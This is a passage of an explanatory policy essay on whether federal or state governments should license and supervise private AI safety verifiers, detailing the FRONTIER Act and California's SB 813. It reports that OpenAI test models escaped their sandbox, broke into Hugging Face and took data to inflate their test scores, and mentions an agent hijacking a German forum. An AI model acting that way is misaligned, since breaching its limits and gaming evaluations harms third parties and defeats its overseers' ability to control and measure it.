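# Federal or state oversight of the private bodies that verify AI safety

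## What private AI verifiers do and why someone must oversee them

A private AI verifier is an organization, independent of AI companies, that checks how those companies manage the dangers of their models. Since 2025, members of Congress and several state legislatures have written laws and bills that give these organizations an official role. Much of this legislation concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the texts identify these models by training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations. The main worry is catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains the term as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion or more in property damage, in a single incident. Examples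 include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The thresholds differ in other laws.

A model trained in California can cause harm in every other state. This has started an argument over whether the federal government, the states, or some combination should supervise the verifiers.

Private verification of AI safety has three layers: the developer, the verifier and the overseer. The developer must submit to checking by the verifier or, under some laws, may volunteer for it. A verifier that a government has licensed or designated is usually called an independent verification organization, or IVO, in statute. The overseer is a public body, such as a state attorney general or a federal under secretary, that decides who may be a verifier and can revoke that status. It need not test AI models itself.

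Supporters of private verification expect competing private organizations to invent AI safety tests faster than a government agency would. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that private verifiers are needed because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Congress could instead give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models.

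### One verification from start to finish

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sets out the dealings between a developer and its verifiers. A large developer must first publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it decides whether to release a model, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, and how it responds to incidents. For example, a company's framework might promise to test each new model for its ability to help people make pathogens, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated level.

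Once a year the company must hire an outside auditor to check whether it kept that promise. The auditor looks at records, staff and systems, and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework, where and why it departed from the framework, and whether the senior people responsible for it have real authority. This is a compliance audit, so it doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate. A company with a weak pathogen test, or a level set far too high, still passes if it ran the test and respected the level.

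An adequacy assessment addresses that weakness. The largest developers must also retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, similarly says that the IVO judges whether the framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it, while the auditor certifies that the company does follow it. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very open, and two competent verifiers could disagree about the same evidence because they would first have to put a value on the benefits.

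The IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules to protect its trade secrets, but the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a license, since the bill prescribes no particular tests. One likely method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For the pathogen case, they would attack the model's safeguards and measure whether the model gives an amateur more help than is available elsewhere.

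The IVO reports at least every six months. It must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to bargain over the findings. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any deficiencies, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections would be enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send its response to the government and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later learns something that overturns an earlier favorable finding, it has seven days to file a supplement.

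An unfavorable report does not by itself take a model off the market. A developer that refuses access or fails to respond faces civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General can seek a court order to make it comply. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model.

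Voluntary schemes rely on a reward instead. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), a bill introduced but not enacted, would give a developer whose model held a valid verification a rebuttable presumption against liability in lawsuits over the kinds of injury the verifier had checked for. The court would start by assuming that the developer was not liable, and the injured person would have to overcome that assumption. A developer that stopped cooperating with monitoring would lose its verification and this protection.

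### From regulatory markets to model legislation

The idea is older than the current bills. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, released *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), the fuller version, starts from two shortcomings of existing governance: legislatures and agencies cannot turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough, and when industry writes the standards instead, companies settle questions of value that accountable governments should decide.

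Under the proposed system, government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and require companies to buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice. It would license those regulators, audit their results and revoke the licenses of those that fall short. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but are not meant to compete on how well they protect the public, because the license sets that standard.

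Hadfield and Clark have no strong preference about which level of government issues the license. A nation, province or city could set its own required outcomes and license private regulators to meet them, and one regulator could hold licenses from many governments. A company would pick a regulator whose licenses covered the places where it wanted to do business. Governments could keep different goals without forcing every company through a separate process in each place. This is an attractive way to handle multiple jurisdictions, but it assumes that they will accept many of the same private regulators.

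Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapted the model to American conditions and made it voluntary. Ball mainly objects that under existing tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI. Under his proposal, a developer that opts in and meets a private body's security and safety standards would gain a safe harbor from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

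Government has a smaller role in this version. A commission would license the private bodies, re-examine them periodically, investigate them and revoke their licenses for negligence. The private bodies would write the standards, and Ball would deny the commission broad rulemaking power to guard against mission creep and political interference. Ball prefers federal oversight because the federal government can ensure one nationwide legal standard and has the most relevant expertise. But most AI legislation was happening in the states, so Ball designed the scheme to work there too. The federal commission would have seats for officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). States have no equivalent posts, so Ball would give those seats to the attorney general and the heads of public research universities.

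Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the proposal into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* presents it as an alternative to both federal preemption and a patchwork of state rules. A state or the federal government would set safety goals and authorize IVOs, and verification would be voluntary for companies. States would recognize one another's results, much as they do with driver's licenses. If the federal government later wanted to take over, an authority such as NIST could set the goals and approve the IVOs.

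On paper, then, Fathom's design returns the job of setting outcomes to government. The Minnesota bill follows the same design but is less clear about who sets them. The verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the metrics and targets, and the commissioner of commerce decides whether the plan is adequate. The verifier may also change its methods later. The changes take effect as soon as it notifies the commissioner, who then has six months to reject them. The commissioner could use these powers to considerable effect with expert staff, but without them would mostly be approving what verifiers had written.

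### Why an overseer is necessary

If government let developers hire any verifier they liked, the public, insurers, business customers and courts that rely on verifications would have great trouble telling a good one from a bad one. Outsiders see at most a redacted report. Even experts struggle, because it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, as the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*. Reputation may not expose careless verifiers the way it eventually exposes poor sellers in many trades. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could have the same record as a careful one for years.

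A developer notices at once when one verifier is cheaper, quicker or raises fewer awkward findings than another. Ball describes two developers that seek certification from the regulator known to be the most lenient. Neither has to be dishonest to do this, and a strict verifier that loses clients will feel pressure to relax its standards. The AI Frontiers article *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* treats this as the central flaw of the IVO bills, since the developer typically selects and pays the verifier.

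Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger and cite two precedents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies judged the safety of securities without formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors. The Boeing 737 MAX did have an overseer, the Federal Aviation Administration, but its oversight was badly underfunded. The Boeing case is the more useful warning for choosing between federal and state oversight because it shows that establishing an overseer by law is not enough.

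Under Ball's proposal, if a lenient verifier's client causes a major harm, the overseer can revoke the verifier's license, and every other client loses its liability protection too. This gives developers a reason to avoid verifiers known to be lax. Ball concedes that this is a blunt instrument. It also works only if the overseer is willing to use it. If only two or three verifiers serve the whole industry, the overseer might hesitate, because revoking one license could leave several leading developers without protection at once. Hadfield and Clark want many verifiers and easy switching so that the threat stays believable, but they doubt that a market with only two or three developers could support competing verifiers. Easy switching would also suit a developer looking for leniency.

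An overseer can judge a verifier of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but nobody can, or should, wait to count biological attacks. For that case Hadfield and Clark rely instead on a group of experts, who would decide whether a red-teaming company's methods justify "high confidence" in a model's safety. This seems right, but it requires the overseer to understand the tests rather than just watch results. Overseeing adequacy assessments therefore takes much more technical skill than keeping a list of qualified auditors.

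Draft bills have sometimes given the overseer little guidance or power. *SB 813 (McNerney)*, an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), found that an early version of the state's bill gave the attorney general no threshold or specific factors for assessing whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The attorney general could not modify a verifier's plan, and each verifier would audit its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of the few organizations likely to qualify.

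### The legal vocabulary

A license is permission to do a job, which the government grants after examining the applicant. The FRONTIER Act requires anyone who wants to act as an IVO to have one. Registration is less demanding, since an organization joins an official list and accepts the conditions that come with it, but the government does not necessarily vouch for its work. Designation officially gives an organization a special status, though others may do similar work without it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have had a commission register AI auditors and designate qualified ones as IVOs. Legislators do not use these terms consistently. The "license" in Minnesota's bill works more like a designation, because nothing in the bill stops an unlicensed firm from assessing a model.

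Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. The FRONTIER Act would act as a ceiling for state rules on verifying catastrophic risk, because it would bar states from placing new obligations of their own on developers in that area.

### The position in December 2026

So far, the states have passed the laws. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, it creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) under the state's Government Operations Agency and takes effect on January 1. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, to set up a registry of AI auditors. According to Fathom (2026), Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five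 IVOs, Illinois has a frontier-safety statute, SB 315, and Virginia has ordered a study of the IVO model. At last report, Congress had passed no such law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. The Center for Democracy and Technology's September overview of third-party assessment covers executive actions and industry proposals as well as legislation.

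## The case for federal oversight: harms and costs that cross state lines

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put the models in an isolated environment to measure how well they could exploit vulnerable software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), a report for TIME, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software, used it to get into other OpenAI systems and from there reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, so they broke in and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack to local police before it knew whose models were responsible.

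The immediate damage was limited, but supporters of federal oversight understandably cite the case. Once the models were on the internet, it didn't matter which state their target was in. If they had attacked a hospital or power grid instead, the victims might have had no vote in the state that regulated the developer.

State law did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack. California and New York make large developers report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth the duty applies only when an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. This weakness has little to do with jurisdiction, since either state could have chosen a lower threshold and a federal law with the same threshold would have the same gap.

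### Who wants one national standard

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their statement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, makes separate arguments about harm and cost. On harm, Rep. Erin Houchin cited that week's escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." On cost, Rep. Lori Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on," and Rep. Scott Peters contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork."

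The White House had made the cost argument more forcefully in March. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress set one "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones." The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also bears on foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. They could not penalize a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model.

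This is a better argument for keeping states out than for federal supervision of verifiers. The same framework advises Congress against creating a new federal rulemaking body, recommends existing agencies and industry-led standards instead, and does not discuss private verification. PBS reported that the framework also leaves out the most catastrophic risks, such as out-of-control AI agents. The administration has since become more worried about frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report covering events through June 2026, traces the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, but its June executive order made participation voluntary.

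OpenAI has argued for a national standard. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws would be difficult to enforce and would divert money that developers could better spend on safety. Lehane also opposes asking states to do highly technical reviews or, in effect, to make national security decisions for the whole country, partly because federal experts have access to classified systems. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI also argued that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if inconsistent ones slowed their American rivals.

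OpenAI would find one set of rules more convenient than several. Anthropic has much the same interest but sets more conditions. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) would limit preemption to functions that Congress expressly takes over, and it names evaluator licensing as one of them. Congress would first have to pass a law "at least as strong" as Anthropic's proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Both developers therefore accept that the federal government could take exclusive charge of frontier oversight, though Anthropic, at least, would rather keep state authority than trade it for a weak federal law.

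Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, worries that one state's preferences could deny a model to all Americans. Writing in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, Frazier compares AI with pork. California bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, and farmers elsewhere can build new pens to satisfy Californians. Training a separate frontier model for one state is another matter. The comparison is convincing for rules about how developers build models. It is less convincing for verification, since a developer can open its records to a verifier without training anything twice. It would apply if a state's verifier found the safeguards inadequate and the developer had to change the model itself. (Frazier's objection also has a constitutional form, about how far one state may burden commerce in the others.)

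### The economics of federalism

Both arguments draw on economic research that developed around local taxes and pollution. Its best-known result is the decentralization theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates set out in 1972. The theorem holds that people are at least as well off when each place chooses the level of a public service that suits it as they would be under any single level for everyone, because tastes and costs differ and local governments can adjust to them. It assumes that a central government could not provide the service more cheaply, and that the service affects only the people in the place that provides it.

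Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, sorts pollution problems by how the pollution spreads. At one extreme, the quality of a place's environment depends only on its own emissions, and each place should set its own standard. Local drinking water roughly fits this description. At the other extreme, environmental quality depends on the total of everyone's emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so no local government can control the result by itself. In this case, Oates wants the central government to set the standard and tighten it until the benefit of one more unit of improvement, added up over everybody in the nation, equals the cost of that unit.

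Most real pollution falls between these extremes. The amount each place suffers, Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ), then depends on where the emissions occur, as with acid rain drifting downwind. Oates thinks some central intervention is the natural response, but points out that uniform national standards will generally not be efficient.

Catastrophic risk from frontier models looks most like the carbon dioxide case. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a resident of Ohio is in about the same danger whether the developer trained it in California or Texas, so Ohio can do little to protect its residents by regulating only the companies within its borders. The comparison isn't exact, because a state can regulate out-of-state developers that sell to its residents but cannot easily regulate another state's power plants.

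In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Revesz describes a state's incentive to allow pollution that drifts across its borders: it collects the jobs and tax revenue from the polluting business but does not suffer all the harm. The usual remedy is the matching principle, which holds that the regulator's territory should be as large as the area the harm can reach. The International Center for Law & Economics applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that problems on the scale of existential risk are by nature national and international, and so belong with Congress rather than a patchwork of state laws.

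For air pollution, at least, the losses from ignoring the principle can be large. In *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, Spencer Banzhaf and Andrew Chupp used a simulation model of the United States to compare two imperfect policies with an ideal one. When states acted in their own interest, they lost about 31.5% of the ideal policy's potential benefits, compared with only 0.2% under a uniform national policy. The loss from uniformity was unusually small because spillovers between states mattered more than differences among them, and because of the way abatement costs behaved.

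Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The simulation also compares selfish states with a central government that picks the best available uniform policy, which is an optimistic assumption about Congress.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a state is deciding whether to require strict oversight of the verifiers its AI developers use. The oversight would avert $500 million of expected harm across the country, of which about 12%, or $60 million, would have occurred in the state. It would cost $100 million, all of it borne in the state. A government that counts only its own residents' gains and losses would decline, because the $100 million cost exceeds the $60 million benefit, even though the oversight would leave the country $400 million better off.

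Now suppose a different state is considering a rule that would cost $300 million nationwide, because developers would have to change how they operate everywhere. The state would bear only 10% of this cost, or $30 million. The rule would produce $150 million in benefits nationwide, including $40 million in the state. The state would adopt the rule because it would come out $10 million ahead, but the country as a whole would lose $150 million.

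| | State's benefit | State's cost | State's net result | Nation's benefit | Nation's cost | Nation's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | $60m | $100m | −$40m | $500m | $100m | +$400m |
| Second example | $40m | $30m | +$10m | $150m | $300m | −$150m |

The first example supports a federal floor. If Congress required the oversight everywhere, the country would gain the $400 million. A ceiling would achieve nothing, since the state already wants to do too little. Only the second example supports a ceiling. A floor would not restrain a state that is already doing more than the country should want, so Congress would have to forbid the excess.

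Both mistakes come from a gap between the state's share of the benefits and its share of the costs, not from large spillovers alone. In the first example the state has 12% of the benefits and all of the costs; in the second it has about 27% of the benefits and 10% of the costs. If the first state bore only 12% of the costs, it would pay $12 million for a $60 million benefit and would go ahead, even though 88% of the benefits and costs would still fall outside the state.

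Real verification costs probably fall somewhere between the two examples. Most frontier developers have customers and investors across the country, so even California would not bear the whole cost of overseeing the companies based there. A state with no developers would bear even less, and so could more easily make the second mistake.

But the second example also assumes that the rule costs the nation more than it returns, which is very hard to establish for catastrophic risk. The $150 million of benefit could come, for instance, from cutting the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.015 percentage points. If the true cut were 0.03 points, the benefit would be $300 million and the rule would break even. If it were any larger, a ceiling would block a rule that the country should want. I doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of two. Supporters of a ceiling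 are therefore relying on a judgment that state rules are excessive, and that judgment does not follow from the fact that AI crosses state lines.

A subsidy could also leave the decision with the state. In the first example, people elsewhere gain $440 million from the oversight, and a payment of just over $40 million would be enough for the state to adopt it. Oates discusses subsidies of this kind, which a central government could use to induce local governments to consider benefits to outsiders. The other states could in theory raise the money among themselves, but each would prefer that the others pay.

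### One report can serve every state

A verifier's findings about a developer's safeguards are as useful in Ohio as in California, and another state can read the report for almost nothing. It therefore makes sense for states to share verification. But each state may wait for another to pay for a competent overseer, or many states may act and each insist on its own approved verifier.

Suppose a thorough assessment costs $5 million. If ten states each demanded a separate one, the developer would pay $50 million, and the later reports would mostly repeat the first. A second team might catch something the first missed, so some repetition is worth paying for, but ten assessments covering the same questions would be an expensive way to get that benefit. Every additional verifier also needs access to sensitive systems, which creates another place where secrets could leak. In *The AI policy window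 is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) prefers federal assessment partly because Congress could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information.

Duplication between states is limited so far. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes an annual audit requirement in Illinois, a California registry that auditors must join before offering AI audits, and a Virginia study of how to license verifiers. An auditing firm might eventually need approval from several states to do very similar work. That would be a nuisance, but it falls short of ten compulsory audits, since only Illinois among these three states requires frontier developers to undergo one. CSIS found the same obligation in a Michigan bill, which was not close to passing in June.

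Opponents of a ceiling say the patchwork is mostly imaginary. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. CSIS partly agrees, finding that the state and international frameworks it compared have largely converged on duties to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. The frameworks still differ over which developers and risks they cover. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, adds that compliance costs are "a rounding error" for the few extremely well-funded companies to which the most contested state laws apply.

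Weinberg is probably right about the cost of paperwork and of a few extra audits. The objection is weaker if two states' verifiers reach contradictory conclusions, because the developer may have to delay a release or satisfy the stricter one. States could avoid much of this by accepting one another's verifications, as Fathom proposes. A federal license would prevent these conflicts more reliably, because it would not depend on every state cooperating.

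### Do nationwide effects rule out the states?

Economic theory usually favors central government when spillovers are large. *Optimal fiscal federalism* reviews three models of central and local decision-making, and in all three, decentralization is more efficient only when spillovers are fairly small. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007), however, finds that larger spillovers can favor decentralization if local governments would spend more on a public good than the central government would, because each place's residents benefit from what their neighbors provide. This exception is relevant now because Congress has no verification law, and California's and Illinois's efforts may protect people in Ohio at no cost to Ohio's government. Excluding the states before Congress acts would remove this benefit.

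A central standard can leave room for local additions. *Tobin Meets Oates* compares several ways of dividing a public service between levels of government. For a relevant range of preferences, the most efficient system is a common central minimum that local governments may exceed with their own money. This result depends on people caring about what others receive rather than on spillovers, but it still shows that there are options besides fifty separate standards or a single one.

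California's record does not fit the first worked example well. The state hosts many of the leading developers, so it should be the one most tempted to protect their jobs and tax payments while the danger falls mostly on others. Yet in 2025 it passed SB 53, which imposes disclosure and incident-reporting duties, and this year it passed SB 813. Its officials evidently care about more than local gains and losses. Perhaps voters there want protection even at some local cost, or expect good oversight to help the industry.

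The details better fit the theory that hosting the AI industry makes a state more cautious about burdening it. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier and much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after strong industry opposition. CSIS reports that legislators added a compulsory third-party evaluator to SB 53 and then removed it before the final vote, and SB 813 makes verification voluntary. Illinois, which has far fewer frontier developers to lose, made audits compulsory. However, New York also removed third-party evaluations from its law, and Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it, said in a post quoted by Booth that lobbying had weakened its reporting duty. Developers can lobby Congress too, so the same pressure could weaken a federal law for the whole country at once.

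The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned in June that preemption would be one of the quick steps in building a federal framework, while evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors would take years to develop. Displacing state laws first could leave the country with neither those laws nor a working federal framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would make any preemption narrow and conditional on a strong federal framework. It would also have the government provide the assessments at first, because an independent private market for them does not yet exist.

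Some supporters of a federal law have made the same complaint about its drafts. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act, the draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act, to be the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but still harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption, which won over at least one of the draft's critics quoted by Capitol Releases.

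### Harms that cross national borders

If the regulator's territory should match the reach of the harm, the argument seems to extend beyond federal oversight to international oversight. Oates says climate change and ozone depletion "require a global solution," and a pathogen designed with a model's help would also spread across the US border. Less serious incidents have already crossed it. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another OpenAI case, this time with a German victim.

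The problem in the first worked example also arises between countries. Suppose that federal oversight costs Americans $600 million and averts $500 million of expected harm in the United States and $2 billion abroad. A federal government that counts only the effects on Americans would reject it, although it would make the world $1.9 billion better off. Moving oversight from California to the federal government therefore reduces the spillover problem but does not eliminate it.

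Lehane replies that national law is the first step toward international rules. A federal standard would give the United States something to offer other countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a US-led forum to establish accepted standards and provide expert analysis of risks. By September Lehane was also writing that compatible international standards would be necessary, since failures could have consequences far beyond the country that developed the model. The White House framework cites foreign policy as a reason to exclude the states but does not address international oversight.

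This reply is reasonable, since no world authority exists that could license verifiers, and the federal government is much better placed than California to negotiate with Germany or China. But it changes the principle from oversight by the government whose territory matches the harm to oversight by the largest government able and willing to act. Until Congress passes a law, that means the states. Lehane accepts this in practice. OpenAI still wants technical assessments to be a federal requirement, but in September it endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 until Congress acts.

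## How the FRONTIER Act would license and supervise verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. It would make the Commerce Department the national overseer of AI verifiers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the most important change is that it would no longer preempt stronger state laws. The July text is still the best guide to the licensing system because it details the powers and deadlines.

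### Which developers need a licensed verifier

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. Further duties depend on the company's size over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must publish a safety framework and undergo the annual compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, needs both the annual audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

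The auditor does not need a license, but it must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. No official checks compliance with these requirements before the audit begins.

This lighter treatment is defensible because, as the Foundation for American Innovation argues, an audit is much easier than an IVO's assessment. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, which would limit a large developer's discretion in writing its own. How much protection this adds depends on how strict the requirements are, which the bill does not specify. It lists only the subjects they must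 cover, such as risk thresholds and cybersecurity.

Under the size test, a company needs IVO assessment only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The Foundation points out that a research venture with nothing to sell yet could therefore spend well over $10 billion without being assessed. With less than $50 million in revenue, such a venture would also not count as large, so it would need neither an audit nor a published framework. The Foundation would require assessment of any company that meets either threshold.

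It also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the law might not cover it.

### Getting and losing a license

An organization that wants to be an IVO must send the Under Secretary a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, and how it would keep its methods up to date as models change. The applicant must also describe its staff's technical qualifications and list any subcontractors. An IVO could, for instance, hire a biosecurity laboratory for part of an assessment, but it would remain responsible for the whole report. Subcontracting should help smaller organizations, since few are likely to employ their own experts in biology, hacking and loss of control.

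Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill uses this standard to weigh benefits against risks.

Taken literally, this requires too much of a verifier, which can discover that safeguards are weak but can't strengthen them. The Under Secretary would presumably accept a plan that could reliably detect weak safeguards. Judging whether a plan could do so is still scientifically difficult, and the bill provides for expert panels on particular risks to advise on granting and revoking licenses. Hadfield and Clark propose using similar experts where an overseer can't simply count accidents.

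The Under Secretary's regulations must also specify the findings that require revoking an IVO's license. Some concern the IVO's conduct, such as submitting a misleading plan, departing seriously from the plan, losing its independence or neglecting its reporting duties. An IVO that has done nothing wrong can also lose its license if technical progress makes its methods obsolete.

The most demanding ground for losing a license is that models the IVO has verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, even if no disaster has occurred. The IVO can defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. That is mostly good, but they might also pad their reports with minor warnings that make the serious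 ones harder to notice.

Mandatory revocation partly addresses the worry that an overseer would hesitate to close one of only two or three verifiers. But the Under Secretary must first make the finding that triggers revocation, and a reluctant official can delay that for a long time. The regulations may provide for corrective action short of revocation. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings but sets no fine for doing so, though general laws against false statements to the government would presumably still apply.

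The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, would give Congress an independent report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the industry.

### One assessment by the calendar

An IVO may report more often than the six-month minimum if the risks are changing quickly. Its regular reports and the supplemental ones that correct earlier findings follow different timetables:

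| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the Under Secretary and developer | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer tells the IVO how it will respond | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| IVO gives its opinion on the response | Within 7 days, so by day 21 | Within 7 days, so by day 14 |
| Developer files its response and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |
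| Developer publishes a summary and redacted report | By day 30 | Not required |

Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a developer's safeguards to keep its AI from helping people make pathogens are too weak. The developer has until March 15 to describe its corrections. If it takes all of that time, the IVO has until March 22 to judge them. An unfavorable opinion that day would leave the developer nine days to propose better corrections before the March 31 filing deadline. The next regular report would be due by September 1.

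The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the corrections. The developer faces penalties for missing a filing or misrepresenting facts in one, but it could file on time, include the IVO's opinion that its response was inadequate, and keep selling the model. Outsiders would see the original criticism, but not necessarily the IVO's opinion of the response.

They might learn even less from a supplemental report. The publication duty covers only regular reports, and anything the Under Secretary receives is exempt from freedom-of-information requests under the bill. A business customer could therefore read a favorable report in March and not learn until September that the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion in April. This looks like a drafting oversight that a short amendment would fix.

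The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment without waiting for the next report, to reproduce a finding, check that the developer has made its corrections, or follow up a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident even if nobody is hurt. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI would probably have had to notify the Under Secretary within 72 hours under the Act, and the Under Secretary could have ordered a new assessment.

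### When a risk is imminent

When an IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary decides whether to stop the model. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can reject the advice, and can also act without a referral.

For example, if the IVO identifies such a risk on May 10, it has 72 hours, until May 13, to refer the case. The Secretary could then serve a provisional order on May 14 suspending the model. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order could last up to 45 days, until June 28.

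The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A request on May 24 would require a decision by June 23, leaving the Secretary only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding based on current facts for each renewal.

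An order under the act can cover a model that the developer uses only internally, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years. A court could block a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose about six weeks of business because of a mistaken order.

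The bill also defines an imminent risk loosely, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and it counts any foreseeable and material risk of sufficient size as catastrophic. Almost any dangerous model on the market arguably poses a present risk under that definition. The Secretary could use this wording to act early out of caution or to recklessly punish a company. The main protections are the hearing where the Secretary must justify the order with adequate evidence, later review by a federal court in Washington, D.C., and the duty to send each order to Congress within three days.

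### What only Congress can provide

A state can license verifiers and set deadlines for their reports, but the FRONTIER Act contains two provisions that no state could reproduce.

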